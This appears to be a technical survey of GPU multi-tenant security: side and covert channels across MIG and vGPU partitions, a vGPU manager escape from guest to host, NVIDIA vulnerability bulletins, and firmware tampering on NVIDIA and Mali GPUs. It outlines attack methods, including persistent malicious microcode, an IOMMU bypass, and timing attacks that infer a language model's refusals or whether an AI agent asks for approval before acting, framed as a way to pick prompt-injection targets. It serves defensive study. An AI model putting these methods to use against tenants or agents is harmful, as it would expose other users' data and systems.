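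MIG also does not partition the PCIe link to the host. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang et al., 2024) demonstrated covert and side channels that bypassed MIG using parts of the GPU outside its compute cores. Attacks on the PCIe link work when the victim moves a lot of data over it, for example while training a model or running one too large for the GPU's memory. A model that fits in GPU memory hardly uses the link once loaded.

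### Page migration on Grace Hopper

NVIDIA's GH200 Grace Hopper module joins a 72-core Arm CPU to a Hopper GPU through a fast link that keeps their caches consistent. A GPU program can read the CPU's memory directly, without waiting for the driver to copy the data first. These reads are slower than reads from the GPU's own memory, so the module moves heavily used pages across:

1. Counters in the GPU's memory management unit record how often GPU programs access each region of CPU memory.

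2. When a counter reaches a threshold, 256 accesses by default, the GPU writes a notification to a buffer and interrupts the CPU.

3. The GPU driver reads the notification, works out which program it concerns, and tells a copy engine to move the page.

4. The driver clears the counter and turns the interrupt back on.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that tenants in different MIG partitions share both the counters and the driver's handling of the interrupts. They built a separate attack on each.

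The GPU has only 256 counters, in eight sets of 32. Each counter covers 2 megabytes of physical memory, and the memory's address determines its set. If a program accesses a new region when its set is full, that region takes over an existing counter and the old count is lost. An attacker can therefore access one of its own pages until the count is just below the threshold for moving the page to the GPU, pause, and then make the last few accesses. If the page stays where it was, its count was lost because another tenant has been accessing memory in the same set.

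This carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors when used as a covert channel. Using two sets at once raised the rate to 15,500 bits per second, with roughly 5% errors. It also worked as a side channel, identifying which of ten benchmark programs another partition was running, with about 94% accuracy. However, the researchers had modified those programs to keep their data in ordinary system memory. A program that copies its data into GPU memory at the start, as much existing software does, would barely affect the counters.

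The second attack relies on the driver that handles migration requests from all the partitions. The driver processes each request in several steps, uses the same work queue for page faults, and may have to wait for locks held by other operations, such as allocating or freeing memory. The attacker triggers migrations of its own pages and counts how many reads it can make before each page moves. On an otherwise idle machine the count is 20 to 30, and a higher count means something else is delaying the driver. A covert channel built this way reached about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but the message got through in only about half of the runs because the sender had little control over the amount of contention.

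This delay revealed more about unsuspecting victims than the counters did. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used it to identify which of 25 sample GPU programs was running, and in a separate test which of 20 language models, with about 94% accuracy in both cases. They also recognized 25 CPU benchmarks, which did not use the GPU, with 89% accuracy. They attribute the CPU result to the lock on a process's memory map, which the driver must take before it moves a page. But each process has its own memory map, so this lock alone does not explain how another tenant's program could delay the attacker.

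The attack estimates the total number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processed in the prompt and answer combined, although the paper's abstract calls this an estimate of prompt length. The average error was 4.6 tokens. The 20 test prompts had 8 to 18 tokens and the answers had 9 to 128, so most of the variation in the total came from the answers. The victim ran one small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, and handled one prompt at a time.

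The victim was also slow, taking about 39 seconds to produce 128 tokens, or 0.3 seconds per token. An error of 4.6 tokens therefore corresponds to about 1.4 seconds. If the timing error stayed the same on a server producing 50 tokens a second, the estimate would be off by about 70 tokens.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue. It called the leakage coarse-grained and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its family of fast links between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attacks work even when attacker and victim do not share the physical link, because driver activity can also cause the delays. They also expect finer measurements to be possible. Two tenants' pages can fall within the same 2-megabyte region and so share a counter, which would let an attacker estimate the victim's access count to within 5%.

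The side channels demonstrated so far can fairly be called "coarse-grained", because they identify programs and estimate lengths but do not recover prompts or weights. The term fits the covert channels less well, because they can carry anything the accomplice can read. At 8,500 bits per second, a covert channel can send a 256-bit encryption key in 0.03 seconds, but would take about five months to send the 14 gigabytes of weights in the earlier 7-billion-parameter example. The practical risk also depends on whether operators divide a GH200 among customers who do not trust one another. Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect them to because the hardware is expensive.

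The tenants in these experiments ran in containers, not virtual machines, so the attacks crossed MIG's hardware boundary and the container boundary, but no hypervisor. A MIG partition inside a container was the strongest separation available on the GH200, because NVIDIA does not support vGPU on Arm systems. With vGPU, each guest would have its own driver. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest that the delays might then reappear in the vGPU manager, which handles requests from all the guests, but they did not test this.

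### Barriers that cross cache partitions

The GH200's counters support a feature that most GPUs lack. Gu, Levine and colleagues instead examined the second-level cache, which MIG explicitly divides, on the widely used H100. They confirmed that one partition cannot evict another's data from this cache, but when they tried other kinds of memory operation, they found one with effects beyond its own partition.

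A *memory barrier* makes a program's earlier memory operations take effect before its later ones. When a program in one partition issued a barrier, the cache in another partition registered extra requests, and a particular type of read there became about 0.7% slower, a difference steady enough to measure. Few programs issue many barriers themselves, but on Hopper GPUs, launching a GPU program also triggers one, and a language model launches many short programs. In one measurement, GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, made about 19,000 launches while answering a single request.

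The pattern of launches reveals which model is running. The attack distinguished 20 language models with about 94% accuracy. The pattern also shows when a model finishes reading its prompt and starts writing, because launches then become more frequent. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo, the attacker could determine the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. Like PAGE404, the experiment assumed that the victim handled one prompt at a time. When several prompts were batched together, the attacker could see that some answers had ended but not which prompts they belonged to.

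The attacker and the victim were unprivileged users of the same system, each with their own MIG partition. The results also held on the H200. On the previous generation's A100 and A30, launches did not trigger barriers. The covert channel still worked on those GPUs, but the attack on language models did not.

NVIDIA asked the researchers to delay publication for three months. It gave no details of a fix for Hopper but said its later Blackwell GPUs have stronger MIG isolation, which weakens the signal. AMD's MI300X can be partitioned in a similar way, though the researchers had no access to one. AMD investigated and planned to tell customers in a notice to keep following established practice against side channels.

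### Attacks between virtual machines

*Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) placed a hypervisor between the tenants, unlike PAGE404 and *Behind Bars*. It used time-sliced vGPU, which Microsoft Azure, Alibaba, Tencent and Vultr offer. The attacker fully controlled its own guest but had no access to the victim's guest or the host, and had to be on the same physical GPU as the victim.

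Guests take turns on the GPU in time slices lasting milliseconds, which rules out attacks that rely on two programs competing in real time. However, TLB entries remain from one slice to the next. The attacker fills the TLB with its own translations, waits for the victim's slice to pass, and checks which ones are gone. Jin and colleagues found that GPU programs under vGPU get the same addresses every time, whereas operating systems commonly randomize them. This makes the attack easier because a victim's activity leaves similar traces from one run to the next.

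On an NVIDIA A10, researchers identified which of 100 websites a user was visiting on a virtual desktop, with 91% accuracy. They had trained their classifier on traces from a different guest, so they didn't need access to the victim's machine. The classifier was right every time for 44 of the sites and 45% of the time for the two hardest. In a second test, they detected whether an opponent in the game Counter-Strike 2 was hiding at a particular spot. The game does not draw hidden players, but it probably still does a little GPU work to decide whether they are visible.

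NVIDIA asked the researchers not to disclose the attack, then lifted the embargo in March 2025 after deciding the issue was "not a bug". It also said newer GPUs would isolate TLBs better.

MIG with vGPU should be harder to attack, since the guests then have separate compute units and caches as well as separate drivers. NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU* recommends this combination for multi-tenant environments that need strong isolation. But according to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, *MIGraine* (2026), by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, used contention in page-fault handling to gain information across MIG partitions, even when each partition was a separate vGPU.

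### Tenants on separate GPUs, or inside one partition

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, found a leak that remains even when each tenant has a whole GPU. Both GPUs use DMA to reach the host's main memory, and their requests can go through the same memory controller. The attacker repeatedly reads its own buffer in main memory and times the reads.

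The IOMMU, which protects the host from stray DMA, seems to produce much of the signal. It keeps its tables in main memory and caches recent translations. When a victim's transfers touch more pages than this cache can hold, the IOMMU reads its tables more often, and these reads compete with the attacker's. In one test, the victim transferred data at a constant 4 gigabytes per second. Spreading the transfers over a large area of memory slowed the attacker's reads by 80 nanoseconds, while reusing a small area had almost no effect. Turning off the IOMMU's translation removed the signal, and turning it back on restored it.

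Song and colleagues used the channel to measure how long a language model on another GPU spent on each answer. The estimated lengths ranked the answers almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99 with the real lengths. Because refusals are often short, the attacker could also infer whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on refusals and on other answers) of up to 95.5%. The attacks failed on about a third of new victim processes, usually because the attacker could not tell where one answer ended and the next began.

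The attacks also require steady traffic from the GPU to main memory, such as when a model keeps part of its data there. A production serving system that sent data in bursts leaked nothing measurable. The channel worked across processes, containers and user accounts. It could plausibly extend to guests with passthrough GPUs, since they may also share a memory controller, but Song and colleagues did not demonstrate this.

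In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied much weaker separation, with attacker and victim running as separate processes on one A100 and sharing either the whole card or a single MIG partition. The victim was an AI agent instructed either to ask for approval before consequential actions or to proceed without asking. An attacker who knows which agents don't ask can choose better targets for prompt injection, in which hidden text in a document or web page redirects an agent.

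The leak comes from the structure of a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, process each token. The agent's instructions affect which experts the model selects, even after it has read them and is working on an identical task. Some serving software runs each expert separately, so the selection changes the timing that a neighbouring tenant can observe. In the main test, the attacker identified the active setting with 94.17% balanced accuracy.

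This attacker knew the model, both candidate settings, and the exact tasks in advance. The measurements also raised the victim's typical response time from about 2.5 seconds to 7.5, which an operator could notice. The timing attack did not cross a MIG boundary, but in a separate experiment, a cooperating sender passed a summary of the model's expert choices to another MIG partition by varying the power consumption of the whole card.

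### How far the results carry over to busy clouds

*Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga, Geimer et al., 2026) reviews how 83 papers from leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 evaluated side-channel attacks. It defines 19 recurring flaws, such as testing on a single platform, ignoring noise and comparing results from different set-ups. The average paper had 5.72 of them. The review does not cover the 2026 GPU studies, but the same flaws are worth checking for when reading their figures.

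The covert-channel rates look easy to compare:

| Shared part | GPU | What separated the tenants | Highest reported rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | Ampere data-centre GPUs | MIG partitions | 31,000 |
| Access counters, using two sets | GH200 | MIG partitions and containers | 15,500 |
| Driver's interrupt handling | GH200 | MIG partitions and containers | 8,100 |
| Effects of memory barriers | H100 | MIG partitions | 1,570 |
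| Host memory controller | RTX 6000 Ada | Separate GPUs | 20 |

But the figures do not all measure the same thing. Fayolle and colleagues point out that papers define errors differently, and that a raw bit rate is not comparable with one that allows for errors. The H100 figure is a *channel capacity*, which discounts the raw rate *R* according to the share of wrong bits, *e*:

C = R × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

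The capacity equals the raw rate when there are no errors and falls to zero when half the bits are wrong, because the receiver then does no better than guessing. For PAGE404, the formula reduces the rate from 8,500 bits per second to about 7,500 for the counters, and from 8,100 to about 6,100 for the driver. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes that errors only flip bits, whereas PAGE404's error rate also includes lost and inserted bits. The figures also do not account for the half of the driver runs that failed.

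Some side channels become less accurate when moved to another machine. Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained their classifier on a GH200 at a research facility and tested it on one rented from the cloud provider Lambda. Its accuracy at telling the 20 language models apart fell from about 94% to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. The two machines had different driver and CUDA versions, as machines at different providers often do.

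Other tenants add noise, because the attacker can't tell whether a delay comes from the victim or from someone else. Gu, Levine and colleagues measured this effect on their covert channel by running extra programs. One program launching work 1,000 times a second cut the channel's capacity from 1,570 to 1,300 bits per second. Two programs, each launching work 3,000 times a second, cut it to 770. They did not report how much the same noise would reduce the accuracy of identifying models.

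Jin and colleagues argue that side channels may be less noisy in real GPU clouds than in CPU clouds. GPU time is expensive, so fewer tenants share each chip, and they tend to release it as soon as their work is done. This leaves long periods in which an attacker may be alone with the victim. Their argument is plausible for virtual desktops and small rented shares, but weaker for a busy language-model service, which processes many prompts together and so makes it harder to tell when each answer starts and ends.

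Most of the classifiers also choose from a fixed list of programs, models or websites, so they assign one of the listed labels even when the victim is running something else. Rare events also lead to a high share of false alarms. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 1,000 requests, and an attacker classifies both refusals and other answers with 95.5% accuracy. The attacker will flag about 19 refusals and 44 ordinary answers, so only about 30% of the flagged answers will be refusals.

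### What defences cost

Giving each tenant a whole GPU closes every channel inside the chip, but it loses the savings from sharing, since seven tenants who could have shared one card through MIG now need seven. The channel through main memory also remains. Song and colleagues nearly eliminated it by placing tenants on GPUs attached to different memory controllers, but this limits where an operator can put each customer's work, and a machine with only one suitable controller could host only one such tenant.

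Partitioning more of the hardware is the most direct fix for MIG, but it requires new chips and leaves each tenant with fewer resources. For example, dividing the GH200's counters among seven partitions could give each partition one set of 32. Those counters would cover 64 megabytes of main memory at a time instead of 512, so the GPU would miss more of the pages worth moving. *Spy in the GPU-box* proposes partitioning a shared part only when the system detects contention, to reduce the overhead in normal use.

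The driver must also configure each new division correctly. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24197* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver, which set up part of MIG's memory routing insecurely. Changing the partitions could then corrupt data or hang the GPU. The record lists the flaw as a threat to availability, not secrecy.

For vGPU, NVIDIA could close the TLB channel in software by emptying the TLB at the end of every time slice. Each guest would then have to rebuild its translations every few milliseconds, an overhead that Jin and colleagues think may be too high for production use.

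Tenants can add noise themselves. Against the barrier attack, a victim could issue extra barriers at random, but these would slow memory operations much more in its own partition than in others. The victim could issue them from a second partition instead, but would have to rent it. Merging many short GPU programs into a few long ones would also hide the launch pattern, though this takes a lot of engineering and is difficult for software built on NVIDIA's closed libraries. Song and colleagues made the victim's memory traffic touch a similar number of pages whatever the victim was doing, which left their attacker able only to guess.

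Detecting an attack is harder under MIG than on an undivided GPU. Earlier detectors monitored the GPU's performance counters for signs of contention, but MIG gives each partition its own counters, so a detector in the victim's partition is unlikely to notice an attacker in another. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest monitoring all the partitions from the host. Another defence is to block access to the counters, but Dark Reading noted in 2018 that this would break many existing applications, and it does not stop an attacker who relies only on timing.

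In some cases, the operator can keep the secret out of the GPU's work. Fu and colleagues moved the agent's approval rule from the model's instructions to a separate program that checked each proposed action. Their timing classifier stopped working, and the agent's decisions still followed the rule. However, they used a fixed set of actions and gave the checking program reliable information about what the user had authorized. An agent with open-ended tools would need another trustworthy source for that information.

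## Escaping a virtual machine through the virtual GPU manager

A flaw in the software that divides up the GPU can be far worse than a side channel, which lets one tenant learn something about another. A guest that takes control of that software may control the host and every other guest on it. In NVIDIA's vGPU, the most exposed part is the vGPU manager, which reads messages from guests and acts on them with the host's privileges.

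### A second interface between guests and the host

Qian (2021), in *Another Road Leads to the Host*, traced the path of the management requests that a vGPU guest sends to the host. Wenxiang Qian works for Tencent Blade Team, a security research group at the Chinese internet company Tencent, and presented the work at the Black Hat security conference. On the Linux host he studied, a request went through these steps:

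1. The guest's kernel-mode driver puts a message into memory that the guest and host share. The message has a short header with a command number, followed by the data for that command.

2. The vGPU manager copies the message, up to a limit of 4,096 bytes, into its own memory. It checks the size, a fixed signature and whether it can parse the message on this system.

3. The manager uses the command number to choose a function that handles the request. There are commands for reporting the guest's driver version, controlling DMA, updating page-table entries and asking how busy the GPU is.

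4. The manager rearranges the data and passes it to NVIDIA's kernel module on the host, which runs in ring 0.

5. The manager sends the result, or an error message, back to the guest.

The hypervisor does not interpret these messages. Attackers have also found flaws in the hypervisor's own interface to the guest, but researchers have studied that interface for years. Qian contrasted "well-analyzed hypervisors" with vGPU, which had received little study. NVIDIA kept the critical parts of its code closed and obscured the function names, which slowed outside review. A hypervisor's good security record, which might be why an operator chose it, does not cover the second interface that vGPU adds.

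The manager also runs as root, the administrator account on Linux. An attacker who can make it run their code from a guest therefore gains control of the host without needing a flaw in the hypervisor. With passthrough, the host does not start the manager for the guest, so this attack is not possible. It remains possible with MIG because vGPU guests on separate MIG partitions still depend on a manager on the host.

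### From a guest message to root on the host

Qian modified NVIDIA's guest driver to send messages he designed himself. Any tenant could do the same, so the manager has to treat every field of every message as potentially malicious, including fields that NVIDIA's unmodified driver would always fill in correctly.

Qian worked out the message format by reverse-engineering the host software. He then used *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. One fuzzer, aimed at the code that prepares error messages, found a single crash, which NVIDIA had already fixed in a newer version. He also searched the decompiled code for places where the manager wrote a memory address into its reply to the guest, and found three.

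Qian reported five flaws in the handling of messages. Three were out-of-bounds writes, in which a program stores data outside the memory it has set aside and overwrites whatever is there. The fourth allowed reading and writing out of bounds, and the fifth leaked information. He also found a flaw in a kernel driver that let a guest write to kernel addresses of its choice, but the escape he presented did not require it.

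That escape combined an overflow with a leak. The overflow was in the function that handles DMA requests. That function reserved a buffer sized for the requested operation, then copied in data from the message without checking that it would fit. The manager had already checked the size and format of the whole message, but a message that passed those checks could still overflow the smaller buffer.

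An attacker who can overwrite memory usually also needs to know what is stored where. Operating systems make this difficult by loading programs at random addresses, but the leak revealed one of those addresses. Randomization was also turned off for the manager's main program, and some of the manager's memory was both writable and executable, so an attacker could place instructions there and run them. These two weaknesses made the overflow much easier to exploit, though they would not have let a guest in by themselves.

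Qian said the attack gave root access "regardless of the hypervisor". The slides name only the host software for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, so the claim about other hypervisors seems to rest on NVIDIA supplying the manager for all of them. NVIDIA's later records support that premise. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* (2026), which covers a flaw in the manager from May 2026, lists affected versions for XenServer, VMware vSphere, Red Hat's KVM, Ubuntu, and Microsoft's Azure Local and Windows Server. One flaw in the manager can therefore affect hypervisors from competing vendors, though the steps from the manager to full control of the host may differ between them.

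Qian reported his findings in February 2021. NVIDIA fixed three of the flaws that April and planned to fix a fourth at the end of July.

### NVIDIA's bulletins in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA announces fixes in security bulletins. Each flaw gets a CVE number (a public identifier), a severity score out of 10 and a one-paragraph description, which usually includes the component at fault, who could attack it and what the attacker might achieve. A flaw counts as a possible escape if a guest can trigger it in host software and gain control there.

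Two flaws in the July 2025 bulletin fit that description. According to Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*, a malicious guest could overflow a buffer in the manager in two separate ways, either of which might let it run code. A third flaw also crosses from guest to host, by giving a guest access to "global resources". Its only listed effect is denial of service, which could still interrupt other tenants' work on a shared GPU.

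The fourth flaw let a guest read GPU-wide activity measurements, which other guests' work could affect. NVIDIA gave this side channel a CVE number, though it had dismissed the TLB channel that Jin and colleagues reported. Here the guest could read the measurements directly from the manager, whereas a TLB attacker infers activity from timing.

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for October covered six flaws, only one of them in the virtual GPU manager. A guest could make the manager use an uninitialized pointer, which might lead to code execution. NVIDIA credits the discovery to Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida of VU Amsterdam, the researchers behind *MIGraine*.

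The May 2026 bulletin announced fixes for 14 flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. One of them, CVE-2026-24200, could let the manager keep using memory after freeing it, which might allow an attacker to run code. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* also lists an out-of-bounds access in the manager that might expose or alter data. Neither description identifies the attacker as a guest.

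The bulletin of 30 September 2026 was much larger. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 114 flaws, 98 of them in the display driver and its firmware. The other 16 were in vGPU, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). One of these, CVE-2026-47574 in the Linux vGPU manager, had a score of 9.9 and was the only flaw in the bulletin that NVIDIA classed as critical.

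stack.watch's *NVIDIA Virtual Gpu Manager*, a page of a site that tracks published flaws, has descriptions of all 16. Six name a guest as the attacker. The other ten refer only to "an attacker" or "a user", which could mean a guest or someone with an account on the host.

| Bulletin | Flaws in vGPU | Guest named as attacker | Might run code | Can only deny service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | At least 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
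| October 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| May 2026 | At least 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| September 2026 | 16 | 6 | 15 | 0 |

Seven of the September flaws are out-of-bounds reads and five are out-of-bounds writes, the same broad classes that Qian found in 2021. In two of the writes, a guest sends the host a malformed message, much as Qian did. Ten of the 16 flaws are in kernel-mode code, where a successful attacker would not need to escape the manager's process first.

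Three other vulnerabilities are in firmware or in parts of vGPU that involve the GSP. In one of them, a guest's message causes an out-of-bounds write in a "GSP plugin". Qian's 2021 slides show the manager's plugin only as a program on the host's CPU, so some of the work of interpreting guest messages has evidently moved to the GPU. The host is still at risk because its driver trusts messages from the firmware.

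The public description of the critical flaw gives its class as "incorrect resource transfer between spheres", meaning that software passes a resource between security domains in a way that gives unintended control over it. The description does not identify the resource or specify whether a guest can trigger the transfer. The 9.9 score suggests that NVIDIA considered the virtual-machine boundary seriously at risk, but the description does not explain how.

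On 7 December 2026, NVIDIA announced another flaw, in its Linux driver. Schock (2026) reports in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* that a local user could alter memory that is shared with the host and should be read-only. NVIDIA rated its severity 8.8 and listed vGPU guest drivers among the affected software. It credited Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing, with finding the flaw.

### How to read the counts and scores

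Not all of the 114 flaws are ways to escape from a virtual machine. Most are in the display driver, and what an attacker gains from them depends on whether that driver runs in a guest's kernel or, as with containers, in the host's. Of the 34 display-driver flaws from 30 September that stack.watch shows beside the vGPU ones, nine would not give an attacker control of either kernel. They can only deny service, for example by crashing the kernel or using up its memory.

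The effects listed for the vGPU flaws may be closer to a worst case than to what an attacker could reliably do. All seven out-of-bounds reads come with a warning that they could allow code execution, though an out-of-bounds read on its own usually exposes data or causes a crash. The warning is reasonable because attackers can combine flaws, as Qian did, but it does not mean that anyone has built a working escape from each flaw.

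Severity scores do not reliably separate escapes from other flaws either. They are calculated under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), partly from whether the damage extends beyond the flawed component's own security domain. If a local attacker needs few privileges, faces no special obstacles and can fully compromise secrecy, integrity and availability, the flaw scores 7.8 when the damage stays inside that domain and 8.8 when it spreads. If the same attacker can also work over a network, the 8.8 rises to 9.9.

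Tenable scores one of the July 2025 overflows at 7.8 and marks the damage as contained, even though a guest that takes over the manager has clearly crossed a boundary. The highest-rated flaw in the May 2026 bulletin scored 8.8, and the UAE Cyber Security Council places it in the Linux display driver. For the critical September flaw, stack.watch shows a score of 7.8 and HardverFokusz.hu reports 9.9. Different ratings of the attacker's access and the reach of the damage could account for the whole gap.

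Yearly totals are even harder to interpret. stack.watch counts 4 flaws in the vGPU manager for 2025 and 64 for 2026. The 2025 figure is too low, since that year's July and October bulletins alone contain five flaws in the manager. The 2026 figure is too high because it includes at least 34 flaws from the display driver.

A large rise remains after allowing for this, and it extends well beyond vGPU. Across all NVIDIA products, stack.watch's *NVIDIA* lists 34 flaws in 2024, 174 in 2025 and 418 in 2026 up to mid-November. Many of the recent ones are in unrelated software for storing data, scheduling jobs or training models. More searching for flaws, fuller reporting and a longer list of products are likelier causes of such a broad rise than a sudden decline in the quality of the vGPU code.

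Some of the flaws are also older than the surge in reports. CVE-2026-24200 affects every supported line of the vGPU software, the oldest of which dates from 2023, so the mistake had probably been there for years. Five of the out-of-bounds reads in the September bulletin have identical descriptions, which would fit a systematic search through one body of code, though NVIDIA may use standard wording for similar flaws.

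As of August 2026, NVIDIA had credited no outside finder in its list of acknowledgments for the July 2025 and May 2026 flaws in the manager described above. NVIDIA's own staff may have found them, or the finders may have preferred to stay anonymous. The record for CVE-2026-24200 lists the source of the discovery as "unknown".

NVIDIA's list also credits automated tools. It names Atuin, an "Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine", together with researchers at Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, for finding a flaw in 2025, and it thanks an AI testing agent from the security company Wiz. Neither credit is for any of the vGPU flaws described here, and the list predates the September bulletin, so it doesn't show whether AI tools helped find the flaws in that bulletin.

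The cause of the rise makes little difference to how urgent an update is for an operator. If better searching explains the rise, the software was less safe in earlier years than its short list of known flaws suggested, and attackers with similar tools could find the remaining flaws. Public evidence of attacks on the manager is limited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation of one of the July 2025 overflows, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), or of CVE-2026-24200, according to MITRE's record. But CISA made both assessments within days of publication, and ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that attackers have since used unspecified NVIDIA driver flaws to reach a hypervisor at a South Korean cloud provider.

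### Reducing the exposure

Qian's main advice was to update the software regularly. Only the operator can update the manager, because it runs on the host, so a tenant with an up-to-date guest driver may still be sharing a host with an old manager. Schock notes that an update to the Linux driver takes effect only after the kernel module reloads, which on a vGPU host means stopping the guests that use it or moving them elsewhere.

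Where no fix exists yet, Qian suggested disabling vulnerable functions that guests rarely need. This prevents attackers from reaching the flawed code, but someone must modify NVIDIA's closed software without breaking it. He also recommended using a firewall to restrict the manager, running intrusion-prevention software on the host and investigating unusual crashes there. Crashes are a useful warning because failed attempts to corrupt memory often cause them. An attacker who gains root access to the host may be able to switch off the firewall and the intrusion-prevention software. An attack on the host's kernel module would bypass restrictions that apply only to the manager's process.

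An operator who cannot accept this risk can use passthrough, which gives each tenant a whole GPU. The guest then has no vGPU manager to attack, but its driver communicates directly with the card's firmware, which stays on the card for the next tenant.

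## GPU firmware that a guest or driver can tamper with

An attacker who can reach a GPU's firmware can try to replace it with altered code, or can send the genuine firmware a request that it mishandles. Either could expose other tenants, because the firmware manages the whole GPU and can access every tenant's GPU memory. The firmware also runs below the driver, which can do little to check its behavior, and outsiders can seldom read the firmware's source code.

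### What NVIDIA publishes and what it keeps closed

NVIDIA offers the kernel-mode part of its Linux driver in proprietary and open-source versions, both built from the same underlying code. The open-source version is published under the MIT and GPL licences. NVIDIA now installs it by default, and Blackwell and later chips require it.

The open version of NVIDIA's driver depends on the closed GSP firmware. Phoronix, quoting NVIDIA, describes this firmware as one portion of a driver split between the CPU and the GSP. A reader of the published source can follow a request until the driver passes it to the GSP, but cannot read the firmware code that handles it.

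The GSP has also become harder to avoid. According to NVIDIA, administrators using the 550 driver series could still turn off the GSP firmware and have the CPU do its work. But NVIDIA also says the open version of the driver depends on the GSP, so it cannot support GPUs older than Turing. Blackwell works only with the open version, so its users have to run the closed GSP firmware.

Nouveau is an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA cards, written outside the company. Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7* reports that Nouveau gained support for newer GPUs by loading NVIDIA's closed GSP firmware. The interface to that firmware changes between releases, and the code in Linux 6.7 matched the firmware from the 535 series of NVIDIA's driver. An operator therefore can't count on newer, corrected firmware working with an older driver.

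NVIDIA seems unlikely to publish much more of its driver code. In *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, a thread on its developer forum, a user asked whether the libraries outside the kernel would also become open source. Someone who referred to "our GPU driver stack" replied that they knew of no plans to publish any other part of it.

### Altered microcode on older NVIDIA cards

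NVIDIA's GPUs did not always check who had written their firmware. In *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017) replaced the code, which they call microcode, on one of the small Falcon controllers inside a Tesla C2075, a data-centre card already several generations old. The driver loads this microcode each time it initializes the GPU.

The attacker first needed the ability to load a module into the host's kernel, which already gives control of the machine. What the attack added was a way to keep that control unnoticed after losing the original access:

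1. The attacker loads microcode that does the controller's normal work but also contains hidden instructions, then gives up all special privileges.

2. The altered microcode regularly checks a few places in GPU memory for a secret pattern.

3. Later, the attacker runs an ordinary CUDA program that fills GPU memory with the pattern. When the microcode finds it, it uses the controller's DMA engine to write to the host's memory and give a chosen process administrator rights.

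The microcode recognized the pattern in all ten trials. It did its extra work in short bursts, and a graphics test ran at the same frame rate as before. Zhu and colleagues found no trace of the code in the host's memory or the GPU's main memory, because it existed only in the controller's small store. They built the full attack on the open-source Nouveau microcode. With NVIDIA's own microcode, they confirmed only that they could insert simple pieces of code unnoticed.

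The IOMMU should have stopped the writes to host memory, but several major Linux distributions at the time shipped with Intel's IOMMU turned off. The IOMMU slowed data transfers, and NVIDIA's direct transfers between GPUs did not work when it was on.

Zhu and colleagues also bypassed an enabled IOMMU. They added an entry to its table that gave the GPU access to a page of host memory, made the GPU use that page so that the IOMMU cached the translation, and then erased the entry. Linux's "strict" mode clears a cached translation only when the kernel removes its entry properly, so the translation stayed in the cache. On a machine with an almost idle network connection, it was still usable after a day. Heavier network traffic displaced it sooner, and the attack failed while the machine streamed 720p video. Linux's default "deferred" mode, though considered less secure, defeated the attack because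 it regularly emptied the whole cache. But an attacker in control of the kernel could switch from deferred to strict mode by changing one variable.

This does not let a guest escape its virtual machine. A guest with such a card in passthrough controlled its own driver, so it could have loaded altered microcode, but it could not have added the entry to the IOMMU's table, because the hypervisor writes that table. The altered code would probably not have remained for the next tenant either, because that tenant's driver would load fresh microcode.

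NVIDIA blocked most firmware tampering by requiring signed code, starting with its Maxwell generation. Zhu and colleagues note that Falcon controllers on the later Pascal chips could still run unsigned code, but that most of them denied that code access to physical memory. Recent chips also check the GSP's firmware through a chain of signatures at startup.

### MOLE: altered firmware on Arm's Mali GPUs

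Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, still lacked such a check in 2025. In *MOLE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) attacked these GPUs' microcontroller, a small processor that schedules work and allocates resources. Their target was a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area meant to keep data secret even from the operating system and the hypervisor.

Several research designs extend a TEE to the GPU. One approach places a whole virtual machine, including its large GPU driver, inside the TEE. A "shim-style" design protects only a small layer of essential code and leaves the driver outside, where it handles only encrypted data. The protected layer decrypts the data in memory that the driver cannot reach, and the GPU works on it there.

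The driver still has a way to reach the data, because it loads the firmware for the microcontroller, which the designers had treated as part of the GPU. Lu and colleagues tested that assumption by loading altered firmware that wrote a test value to ordinary memory, and nothing rejected it. They then had the firmware write to memory that the TEE was supposed to protect, and this worked too. In the full attack, a compromised driver loads altered firmware, which waits until the protected layer has decrypted the data and then reads it.

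*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that the attack can copy out more than 40 megabytes of data a second, enough to take a one-gigabyte model in 25 seconds. The attack can also change a machine-learning model's output, for example by switching the label an image classifier assigns, while everything appears to run normally.

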